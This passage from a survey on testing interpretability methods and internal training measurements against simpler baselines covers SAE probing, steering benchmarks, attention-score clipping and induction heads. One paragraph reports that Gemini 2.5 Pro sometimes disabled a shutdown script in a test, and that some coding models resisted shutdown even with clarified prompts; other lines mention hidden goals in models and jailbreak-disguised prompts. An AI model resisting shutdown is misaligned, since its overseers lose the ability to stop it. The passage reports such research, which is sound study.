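Many published correlations between internal measurements and performance come from networks that differ widely, while developers mostly compare designs that differ by a few percent in compute efficiency. For example, Shenk and colleagues related layer saturation to accuracy in networks whose layers had from one-sixteenth of the usual number of filters to all of them.

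A short training run is also an imperfect guide, so an internal measurement could still be better. Garrido et al., Kulkarni et al. and Li et al. did not compare the two. That comparison matters most to a developer because the measurement would have to replace the short run.

Kulkarni and colleagues only observed how rank changed when they changed other settings, which doesn't show whether rank itself affects performance. Li and colleagues intervened by adding a term to the training loss that spreads activations apart. After 1,000 steps on Wikipedia text, this lowered GPT-2 small's perplexity from 83.0 to 82.0 at the best learning rate they tried, and by about 3 at the two worse ones. By comparison, changing the learning rate alone lowered it from 111.3 to 83.0. The added term helped more when the model was trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and code, where it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia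 from 166.9 to 155.2 at the same best learning rate. These results come from very early in training, and the advantage might disappear in a full run.

### A validation procedure

A developer who wants to rely on an internal measurement can test it in the following way.

1. **Fix the details in advance.** Choose the layer, the inputs and the rule for making a decision, such as "train the candidate with the highest effective rank". Otherwise it is easy to try many layers and report the one that worked.
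2. **Repeat with different seeds.** Train each of several designs at least three times. If the measurement varies as much between seeds as between designs, it can't choose between those designs.
3. **Compare it with cheap rivals.** These include model size, number of tokens, learning rate, batch size and early validation loss. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) gives a good example of the statistics, in a study of which sentences are hard for language models in 15 African languages. It removes whatever a small model's confidence and the length of the text already predict, then correlates what remains. It also shuffles the labels to see how large a correlation chance alone can produce.
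4. **Give a short training run the same budget.** Use each method to pick the better design from many pairs of similar candidates, then train both designs fully. With 100 independent pairs, guessing would usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a method has to do better than that before its advantage means much. Record how much performance each wrong choice lost as well.
5. **Test on architectures that played no part in developing the rule.** The Pythia results show how a pattern can hold in one family of models and fail in another.
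6. **Intervene.** Change the measurement while keeping the data, model size and amount of computation the same, and retune the learning rate for both versions. If performance doesn't improve, the measurement may still be useful as a warning sign, but not as a target.

Steps 2 to 5 require many trained models. Training ten designs with three seeds each would take 8,640 GPU-hours if the models were the size of those in Hugging Face's main ablations. That is about 5% of the GPU-hours the team used for ablations and debugging for SmolLM3. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 much smaller models in about 3,000 GPU-hours.

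A team that already runs a hundred ablations can, with almost no extra effort, do much of the testing needed to learn whether an internal measurement predicts performance. It can record the measurement early in every run, base no decisions on it, and check at the end of the project whether the measurement would have let the team identify the best runs sooner than the loss curve did.

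## Testing internal analysis against simpler methods

A short training run is the main alternative to an internal measurement for ranking designs. Developers would use probes, dictionaries of features and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) to detect something in a text, correct a model's behaviour or find out why it fails. They can already do all of this by prompting or fine-tuning the model, reading its outputs or training an ordinary classifier. If one of these works as well with less effort, the internal method isn't worth adopting, even if it does everything its inventors say.

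Many interpretability papers don't compare their methods with simpler ones, as Orgad and colleagues complain. Since 2025 several teams have run such comparisons, mostly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the SAEs have mostly performed worse than the simpler methods.

### Steering and detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares how well different methods detect whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and how well they steer a model to include that concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

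They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope's dictionary entries, so each concept was supposed to have its own entry, which should have helped the SAEs. For each concept, the team prepared 144 training examples, half of which contained it.

The simplest internal method they tried, difference in means, needs no training at all. It averages the activations $h$ of the examples with the concept (the set $P$) and of those without it ($N$), and subtracts:

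$$w = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h$$

To detect the concept in a new text, the developer computes $h \cdot w$. To steer the model, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The team scored detection by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$), and the team combined the ratings as

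$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. Steering too hard therefore doesn't help, because the model mentions the bridge but ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
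| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting steered both models better than the internal methods did, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. ReFT-r1, the best internal method and one that Wu and colleagues developed, scored slightly lower on the larger model. Prompting will probably be even harder to beat on today's much larger models.

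The detection results are more favorable to internal methods, and partly to SAEs. Using the training examples to choose the dictionary entry, instead of trusting its published label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels caused most of the SAEs' poor performance. But a classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, reached 0.914. Language models wrote the texts, and a text written to be about baseball tends to contain baseball words, so the task may have been too easy to show what activations add.

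The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any other method but was nearly useless for steering. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction that identifies a behaviour will also control it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted the steering result. They matched dictionary entries for the 9-billion-parameter model with the tags people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums these entries steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still worked better.

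This shows that some dictionary entries steer well, which is more than AxBench suggested. But the team kept the matches that looked best, so it doesn't show that a developer could find a good entry for a particular concept. The concepts also differed from those in the LoRA test and may have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in production.

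### Classifiers built from dictionary entries

SAEs could plausibly improve probing. A classifier that uses only a few readable entries has less room to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw numbers, so it should do better when training data are scarce or faulty. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising front-page headlines and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They did most of the work on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1 8B.

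The dictionary-based classifier for each task was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

The team measured how much a developer would gain from having SAE probes. For each task, they chose whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its result on separate test data, then repeated this without the SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly worse than without them. The SAE probes also didn't help on average when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class much rarer than the other. When the team mislabelled some of the examples, validation data became unreliable, so they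 compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse.

The SAE probes also transferred badly to new kinds of text. One entry identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. After the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the entry responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how easily a weak baseline can make a method look good. When every method saw only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. An SAE probe that could use the whole text won 19.6% of the time against baselines that still saw only the last token. When the baselines also had a reasonable way to use the whole text, this fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team says that this happened repeatedly and that they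 "really wanted SAEs to win".

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on detecting harmful requests from users, a task closer to commercial use. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and tested on different datasets with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included harmless requests that quote harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

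A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE dictionary entry could fit even the training data. About 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstruction had lost some of the information the probe needed.

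Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic SAE research after this and the other negative results. The studies are less independent than they look, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both probing papers and nearly all the experiments used Gemma Scope. Still, both men had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had more reason than most to find a use for it. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried eight SAE designs published over about 14 months, and the newer ones did slightly better, though possibly by chance.

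### Comparing internal methods with one another

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark for methods meant to find where and how a model does something. It covers four tasks and five models, and has two tracks. In one, a method has to find the parts of the network, and the connections between them, that matter most for a task. In the other, it has to find where the model keeps an intermediate result, such as whether to carry a one in an addition. To score a method, the benchmark changes what is at the supposed location and checks whether the output changes as it should.

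Distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the intermediate result to learn which directions hold it, performed best in the second track. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition that used the benchmark, reports substantial further gains from methods that can learn both curved and straight boundaries. Combining several methods helped in the first track.

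MIB can help a developer choose an interpretability tool, but not decide whether to use one instead of prompting or fine-tuning, because the benchmark doesn't include those methods.

The SAE results are consistent with a later test on artificial data for which researchers knew the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. A developer who chooses a dictionary by its reconstruction score could therefore choose one that misses most of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than the artificial data, and nobody can tell which without knowing the true features.

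### Finding a cause nobody has named

In every test that SAEs lost, someone had already named the concept to be detected. A developer can collect examples of a named concept and train a classifier on them, which searches all directions in activation space for the one that best separates the classes. The SAE learned its directions earlier, while being trained to reconstruct the model's activations on text of all kinds, and that training did not require a direction for harmful intent.

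A developer who can't name what they're looking for doesn't know what examples to collect, but can read through the candidates in a dictionary of features. The dictionary doesn't have to be complete or accurate, because a wrong candidate wastes only the time it takes to check.

Smith and colleagues found a spurious correlation in their own data. One of the SAE dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and all the harmful ones were instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They cleaned the data before training the probes, so the SAE contributed to the success of the linear probe that outperformed it.

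Kantamneni and colleagues found two more such problems. In a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, an entry that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an entry for bad grammar repeatedly differed from the official labels and was often right. A panel of three language models rated 25% of a sample of the labels as wrong.

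A simpler method could work here too. The team trained an ordinary logistic regression on the human and AI texts, ran it over 2.8 million tokens of miscellaneous text, and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the case for SAEs only somewhat, because the team already knew the answer when they tried the simpler method. An SAE can also separate cues that a single classifier combines into one direction, which makes weak cues easier to spot.

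SAE dictionaries have helped researchers discover things about models as well as data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project on hallucination in which researchers found, by chance, entries that were active on people and things the model knew facts about. Changing those entries could make the model invent answers to questions it would have declined, or decline questions it could answer. Teams have also used SAEs to uncover a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, but the training data included some obviously suspicious documents, and some of the solutions amounted to searching for them. A developer who has the training data could try that search before using an SAE.

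These are individual successes, and people rarely report reading dictionary entries and finding nothing. But the method takes little effort to try on a dataset, because developers can use a dictionary from another model. Smith and colleagues suggest running the data through an open model that already has one, such as Gemma 2, before training anything larger.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues developed this experience into a general approach they call pragmatic interpretability. They had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active entries, but afterwards couldn't say how useful the lower error was. They learned much more from tasks on which SAEs failed.

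A project in this style starts with a real problem, such as a misleading cue in fine-tuning data that nobody can remove. The researchers then choose a proxy task, a version of the problem they can measure now. In this example, they put the cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to solving the real problem.

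Researchers with a target first try the easiest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and simple steering, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. Researchers who would rather explore without a target can do so for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, which they can extend once. After that, they should find a task that shows their discovery is real, or move on.

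The team's best example of starting simple involved reading the model's reasoning and changing its prompt, without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment where it had been told it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but the team read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took precedence. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

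Nanda and colleagues want to make advanced AI safe, but they say they would take roughly the same approach if they had other goals. Their approach suits developers well, because a developer who wants fewer wrong answers can often measure them directly and has little need for a proxy.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

A proxy task can stop reflecting the goal it stands for. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a badly chosen test but miss any model that lies without writing this down. They recommend continuing to look for ways the proxy and the goal could differ, testing on new kinds of data, and replacing the proxy when it stops being informative. This works for a developer, who can compare the proxy with what happens to real users. It is less reassuring for research on future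 AI systems, which can't be checked this way yet, and the team accepts that some problems have to wait for better models.

A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that measuring success this way will crowd out understanding. It argues that researchers who look inside a model have to do extra work and still compete with people who only write prompts, so the work that survives will be whatever improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned from it. The post's main example is natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions can't be traced to particular parts of an activation and may include things that aren't there.

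Before the post appeared, Nanda and colleagues had given a pragmatic answer, which is that a task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people should be able to predict which small change to the prompt will stop it. This is a good answer for any single project, but it doesn't address the worry about which projects survive, and that worry seems justified for methods that are still immature. The example of natural language autoencoders is weaker, because they have already helped agents find the cause of a model's misalignment, despite the details they invent.

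The objection is weak for a developer, who has to do the extra work and so has good reason to include it in the comparison.

Others think the approach gives up too much. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely, partly because a full account of the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Nanda and colleagues want such work to continue as one bet among several, and are unsure whether too many people are already doing it. They do expect too many researchers to choose curiosity-driven basic science because it appeals to them. They describe their time limit as a point for checking progress, not an order to stop. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both sides, argues that each has noticed something important and missed something else.

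The two-week limit is the hardest part to defend. Nanda and colleagues describe a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose members spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before they found a direction in activation space associated with the model's assistant persona. Nanda and colleagues admit that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere. They exempt Lindsey's group from the usual limits because it has good judgement and early access to new models. Developers also have early access to their own models, but few could spend two months on a search that might not improve their next model.

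### A worked decision

Suppose a company has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to flag harmful requests. The model is 97% accurate on held-out data, but users complain that it flags harmless requests such as "List the parts of a car engine." The developer suspects that the model treats a missing question mark as a sign of harm. The options below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The figures are invented unless they come from earlier estimates.

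1. Count question marks in the training data, which takes minutes. If they appear in 60% of the harmless requests and 1% of the harmful ones, the model could have learned the cue, and the next step is worthwhile. If the shares are about equal, the developer should skip to step 4 and look for another cause.
2. Write 500 harmless requests both as questions and as orders, and run the model on all of them. If it flags 60 only as orders and 3 only as questions, the form of the request clearly matters. A split of 9 to 6 could easily be chance. Deleting the question marks and changing nothing else shows whether the model is reacting to the punctuation or to the wording.
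3. Add harmless orders and harmful questions to the data, fine-tune again and repeat the test. If the complaints stop as well, the developer is finished without having looked at a single activation. If the model passes the test but still flags harmless requests, it probably relies on a second cue that nobody has named.
4. Give a language model a few hundred wrongly flagged requests and a few hundred that passed, and ask how they differ. Fit a word-count classifier to the same two groups and read its largest weights. Check each suggestion as in step 2, and go on only if none of them holds up.
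5. Train a logistic regression on the model's activations to separate the harmful and harmless training examples, then see what it responds to in a few million tokens of ordinary text. Running the model on 2.8 million tokens takes about two minutes on one H100. A strong response to something unrelated to harm is a new suspect. If the responses look like a sensible mixture, a weaker cue may be hiding among them.
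6. Run the training data through Gemma 2 with a ready-made dictionary, and read the 50 entries that differ most between harmful and harmless requests. This needs no training, but it does need an afternoon of somebody's attention. It can only reveal cues in the data, so it will miss a habit that the company's model brought with it from pretraining.
7. Train dictionaries for the company's own model, at around 325 GPU-hours for all its layers. To justify this, the developer needs some evidence that the problem comes from the model and not from the data. Fine-tuning a different base model on the same data would provide it, if the second model didn't make the same mistakes. But the developer would then already have a model that works.

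## Internal findings that changed training methods and architectures

Internal analysis has a better record in training and architecture design than in steering finished models. Several changes now in common use came from looking at activations or weights. The analysis may have saved developers some experiments, but only if it came before the improvement rather than explaining it afterwards.

### Attention scores that grow too large

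For each token, an attention head computes a query, and it compares this with a key for every token it can draw on. The score for a pair of tokens is

$$z = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and the head averages information from the tokens in those proportions. Zhang and colleagues divide a head's weights into a query-key part, which determines where the head attends, and a part that determines what it passes on.

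Large attention scores can stop the query and key weights from learning. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get 73% and 27% of the attention. If the scores grow to 20 and 10, the first token gets 99.995%. Small changes in the scores then hardly affect the shares, so the gradient that could correct the scores is over 4,000 times smaller.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) describes a training failure in a Google image model several times bigger than its predecessors. At around 8 billion parameters, the loss diverged after a few thousand steps. The team found that the attention scores had become extremely large, so that each head put almost all its attention on one token. They fixed this by normalising the queries and keys, which means rescaling each one to a standard size before multiplying them. A normalised query or key of $d$ numbers has length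 $\sqrt{d}$, so their dot product is at most $d$. Attention divides this by $\sqrt{d}$, which limits the score to $\sqrt{d}$, or about 11 for a head with 128 dimensions, unless the network also learns multipliers that enlarge it. With this change the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally, and the team went on to train one with 22 billion.

The remedy already existed, and *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) dates it to 2020. The internal measurement was useful because it showed which of many known techniques would solve the problem.

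Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that developers can study the failure without training a huge model. Small language models also diverged at high enough learning rates, and normalising queries and keys prevented this too. The team recorded the largest attention score 2,000 steps into each run, and every run with a score above 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating the largest score to model size. The curve predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted value.

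They also forced the attention scores in a 10-million-parameter model to take different sizes. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention layers. This is much better evidence than a correlation across finished models, because the team predicted a result before running the experiment and changed the measured quantity directly. It was only one prediction, though, and a developer who normalises queries and keys from the start has little need for such a prediction.

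Wortsman and colleagues then used the same approach to look for lesser-known problems. AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), divides each update by the typical size of the gradient plus a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. As models and learning rates grew, the gradients shrank to about the size of this constant, which then roughly halved the updates. Reducing the constant to $10^{-15}$ lowered the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, though few developers would use such a high rate and the usual benefit is probably smaller. Developers would not have traced the problem to this constant from the loss alone.

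### The clipping rule in Kimi K2

Normalising queries and keys doesn't suit every architecture. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. To save memory when generating text, the model stores a compressed form of the keys and never computes the full keys that normalisation needs. The team also used Muon, a newer optimiser that learned more from each token than AdamW but made attention scores more likely to explode. In a test run of a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest score soon passed 1,000.

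*QK-Clip* (Jianlin Su 苏剑林, 2025) describes what the team tried first. Lowering the learning rate for the query and key weights didn't work, nor did increasing their weight decay. Google's Gemma 2 had used a soft cap, which squeezes the attention scores into a fixed range, but the query-key products kept growing before the cap was applied. Normalising only the parts of the queries and keys that were available controlled the scores, but performance on long texts was terrible. Su then realised that the measured score could be used to trigger the correction.

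After each training step, the rule takes the largest score $S_h$ that head $h$ produced on the current batch. If $S_h$ is above a threshold $\tau$, it rescales that head's query and key weights:

$$W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S_h}\;W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S_h}\;W_k$$

Suppose the threshold is 100 and a head's largest score is 400. The rule halves the head's query and key weights, so the same inputs would now give a score of $400 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 100$. In Kimi K2, all the heads share some of the key weights. The rule leaves those unchanged and makes the whole correction in the query weights.

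The first version used one maximum per layer and shrank every head in the layer together. When the team recorded each head separately, they found that only a few were exploding, so the first version had been shrinking many heads unnecessarily. The final version corrects each head individually.

Moonshot set the threshold at 100 and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The first heads crossed the threshold after about 7,000 of roughly 220,000 steps. Over the first 70,000 steps, the rule applied at least once to 12.7% of heads, or about 500 of the model's 3,904. After that, every head stayed below 100, so the rule had no further effect. To check for side effects, the team trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with a much stricter threshold of 30, and their losses were nearly the same.

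Nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without the rule, so nobody knows how many spikes it prevented. In Moonlight, an earlier 16-billion-parameter model from the same company, the largest score rose to 120 and then fell without clipping, so some of the 500 heads might have recovered without it too. The threshold is also far below the scores of 1,000 or more that did damage in Wortsman and colleagues' small model. Still, the rule seems to do little harm, and a failed run of this size would waste far more compute than the rule uses.

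Other teams have since tried the rule on different models, with mixed results. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a smoother and eventually lower training loss for a self-driving car system with a threshold of 1,000. The clipped model also changed less when its developers converted it from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Its largest attention score was 995, compared with 5,125 for a version with normalised queries and keys. But *Musec* (2026) found that small language models trained with Muon and the clipping rule still oscillated at a high learning rate, so attention scores can't be the only cause of instability. *Controlling changes to attention logits* instead chooses separate learning rates for different weights to limit how much each update can change the scores.

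### A fault that the loss did not show

A recent NVIDIA case shows why developers may want to keep monitoring these numbers even after adding normalisation. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) describe a family of models that fill in missing labels in tables of data. As they trained larger models for longer, the learned factors that multiply the attention scores grew too much. Without normalisation, sudden jumps in the gradients and the loss followed.

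The team normalised the queries and keys, then let the network learn multipliers to enlarge them. This version seemed stable, with an almost constant loss. But the multipliers kept growing in the first layer of the main transformer, and later the gradients began to grow as well. The team therefore kept only one multiplier per head and applied weight decay to it. The released models, with up to 214 million parameters, trained stably with this design.

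Here the analysis came before the change and revealed a problem that wasn't yet visible in the loss. The team still needed ordinary experiments to choose a remedy. Normalising the output of each attention block also stabilised training, but they dropped it because short ablations showed that it lowered accuracy. They suspected a feedback loop in which sharper attention produces larger outputs that encourage even sharper attention, though they could choose a good fix without proving this.

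The same measurement also affected their choice between two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. When they used BF16 to train the models that predict quantities, the average multiplier in that first layer grew to about 30 times its size in FP16, and predictions got worse. So they used FP16 for the first stage of training those models and BF16 afterwards.

### Checking activation sizes as networks get wider

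Developers like to tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a large one. With standard settings this often fails, because activations that start at a normal size grow with the network's width during training. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains why with a network that has one input, $n$ hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = V^{T}Ux$$

$U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights. At the start, the entries of $U$ have a typical size of 1 and those of $V$ are small enough to keep the output at a normal size. One training step adds a multiple $\theta$ of $U$ to $V$, and the same multiple of $V$ to $U$. The new output includes the term

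$$\theta\, U^{T}U\,x$$

$U^{T}U$ is the sum of $n$ squares that average about 1, so it is about $n$. This term is about $256\,\theta x$ with 256 hidden units and about $8{,}192\,\theta x$ with 8,192, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network will be far too high for the wide one.

Maximal update parametrisation (μP) solves this by adjusting each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width. In this example, dividing the learning rate for $V$ by $n$ keeps the term at about $\theta x$ for any width. *Tensor Programs V* used μP to tune a model with 40 million parameters and transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining.

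These adjustments are easy to get wrong, so developers use a coordinate check. They train networks of several widths for a few steps and plot the typical size of each layer's activations. If the scaling is right, the lines for different widths should lie close together, and a layer whose activations grow with width probably has the wrong scaling. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), which proposes a new optimiser, ran the check at five widths from 128 to 2,048, with 20 training steps and five random seeds for each. Activation sizes were the same at every width. The changes in activations shrank slightly as width increased, but by less with each doubling, and the paper cites this as support for reusing the new setting across widths.

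The check can miss some errors. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) explains that the effects of the random starting weights can hide the effects of training until the network is extremely wide, and recommends measuring the two separately. In one example, the behaviour changed only at a width of around 10 million, which would have been hard to predict from the standard check.

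A network that passes the check can still have exploding attention scores. When Wortsman and colleagues used a simple version of μP, the best learning rate stayed the same as models got wider, but they still had to normalise queries and keys to train at high learning rates.

### Why developers use these measurements

These measurements avoid most of the barriers that keep developers from using other kinds of internal analysis. Each is a number or a short list of numbers that a developer can plot beside the loss. Computing them adds almost no computation to training. An attention layer already computes its scores, and even fast kernels track the largest score in each row. A coordinate check needs only a few training steps on small models.

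Most importantly, the developer already knows what a bad value means and what to do about it. If attention scores keep rising, the remedy is normalisation or clipping. If activations grow with width, the scaling of some layer is wrong. Low layer saturation, by contrast, has no single remedy.

These measurements still need some engineering. Su notes that clipping each head separately is awkward when a head's weights are spread over several devices, and a fast attention kernel may need changes to return the maximum. Moonshot had a strong reason to do this work because it needed to complete one very expensive run.

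These numbers can help monitor a network's condition, but none of them shows what it has learned about the world. To design architectures, researchers have more often had to study what particular parts of a network do.

### Zeiler and Fergus's redesign of AlexNet

One of the earliest and clearest cases in which analysis came first involved AlexNet, an image classifier that won a major competition by a wide margin in 2012. Few people could say why it worked or how to improve it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to trace a strong activation back through the layers to the image pattern that caused it.

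Zeiler and Fergus noticed two faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters mostly responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and its second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when something is sampled too coarsely. They reduced the width of the first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2.

The correct label was missing from the five best guesses of a copy of AlexNet for 18.1% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 16.5% for the redesigned network. Fixing the two faults may not account for all of this improvement. The new first layer does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic, because it applies smaller filters at four times as many positions. The redesigned network also has connections between some later layers that AlexNet left out so that it could run on two GPUs.

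Even so, internal analysis led to a specific change that worked, as it did in the later redesigns based on receptive fields. The visualisations were especially useful because training took about 12 days on one GPU, so trying many combinations of filter size and stride would have taken months. A developer today could train such a network in hours and use a program to search the combinations.

### Induction heads and state-space models

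Induction heads are perhaps the best-known finding about the internals of language models. These attention heads let a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. If a story mentions "Captain Ortega" and later reaches the word "Captain" again, induction heads help the model predict "Ortega". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described them in detail in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

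1. In an early layer, one attention head copies information about each token to the token after it. The activation for "Ortega" now includes the fact that it followed "Captain".
2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for a token that followed "Captain". It finds "Ortega" and makes it more likely as the next word.

The team found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier parts of a text. To test the connection, they changed the architecture to mix each token's key with the previous token's key, which performs the first step of the induction mechanism automatically. Two-layer models then improved earlier, and one-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, improved as well. This was good evidence for the mechanism in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

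The finding influenced research on state-space models. These models keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far and update it with each token, rather than looking back at every earlier token. They need much less computation to process long texts, but early versions were clearly worse at language than transformers.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tests to investigate why state-space models did worse than attention at language modeling. One was based on induction heads. In the other, associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer "2" when it sees "a" again. Two earlier state-space designs scored 36% and 7% on the induction test, while attention scored 100%. The team concluded that these designs were bad at remembering particular tokens and comparing tokens across the text. They therefore designed a new layer, H3, in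 which one part remembers the last few tokens, another keeps information for longer, and multiplications compare the two.

H3 scored 100% on the induction test and 99.8% on associative recall. Its perplexity on web text was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 or more for the older designs. A version that kept two attention layers reached 19.6, better than the transformer.

Interpretability research therefore influenced H3 indirectly. Olsson and colleagues had examined the internals of transformers. Fu and colleagues turned that work's finding into a test of outputs and used the test to improve a different architecture, so they didn't need to record any activations. Researchers were already using associative recall to test the memory of neural networks in 2014, before the discovery of induction heads, so Fu and colleagues might well have found the same weakness without any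 interpretability research.

The influence on Mamba, a later and more widely used state-space model, looks weaker. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made the model's updates to its summary depend on the current token, so that it can keep relevant information and ignore the rest. They used an induction test as one of two motivating examples. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba passed the test on sequences of more than a million. But they also note that their mechanism is closely related to the gates in older recurrent networks, which were another obvious source for the idea.

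Later work supports choosing recall as a target. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues compared attention with several designs that use less compute, testing them on real text. They attributed 82% of the perplexity gap to tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the same text. They found this by sorting the models' predictions, again without examining activations.

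In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on associative recall, then altered activations to see where each one connected a key with its value. Transformers made the connection in the middle of the text, using induction heads. Mamba made it only at the end, and succeeded because of a small component called a short convolution, which gives each position access to the last few tokens. H3 failed their version of the test, although its designers had built it to pass a similar one.

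This analysis came after the architectures, so it explains Mamba's success but did not cause it. It could still help developers simplify Mamba by identifying the short convolution as a component that looks minor but shouldn't be removed. The convolution serves much the same function as the part of H3 that stores recent tokens and the mixed keys in Olsson and colleagues' experiment. All three give a layer direct access to the previous token, as the first step of an induction head does.

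### Attention sinks and gated attention

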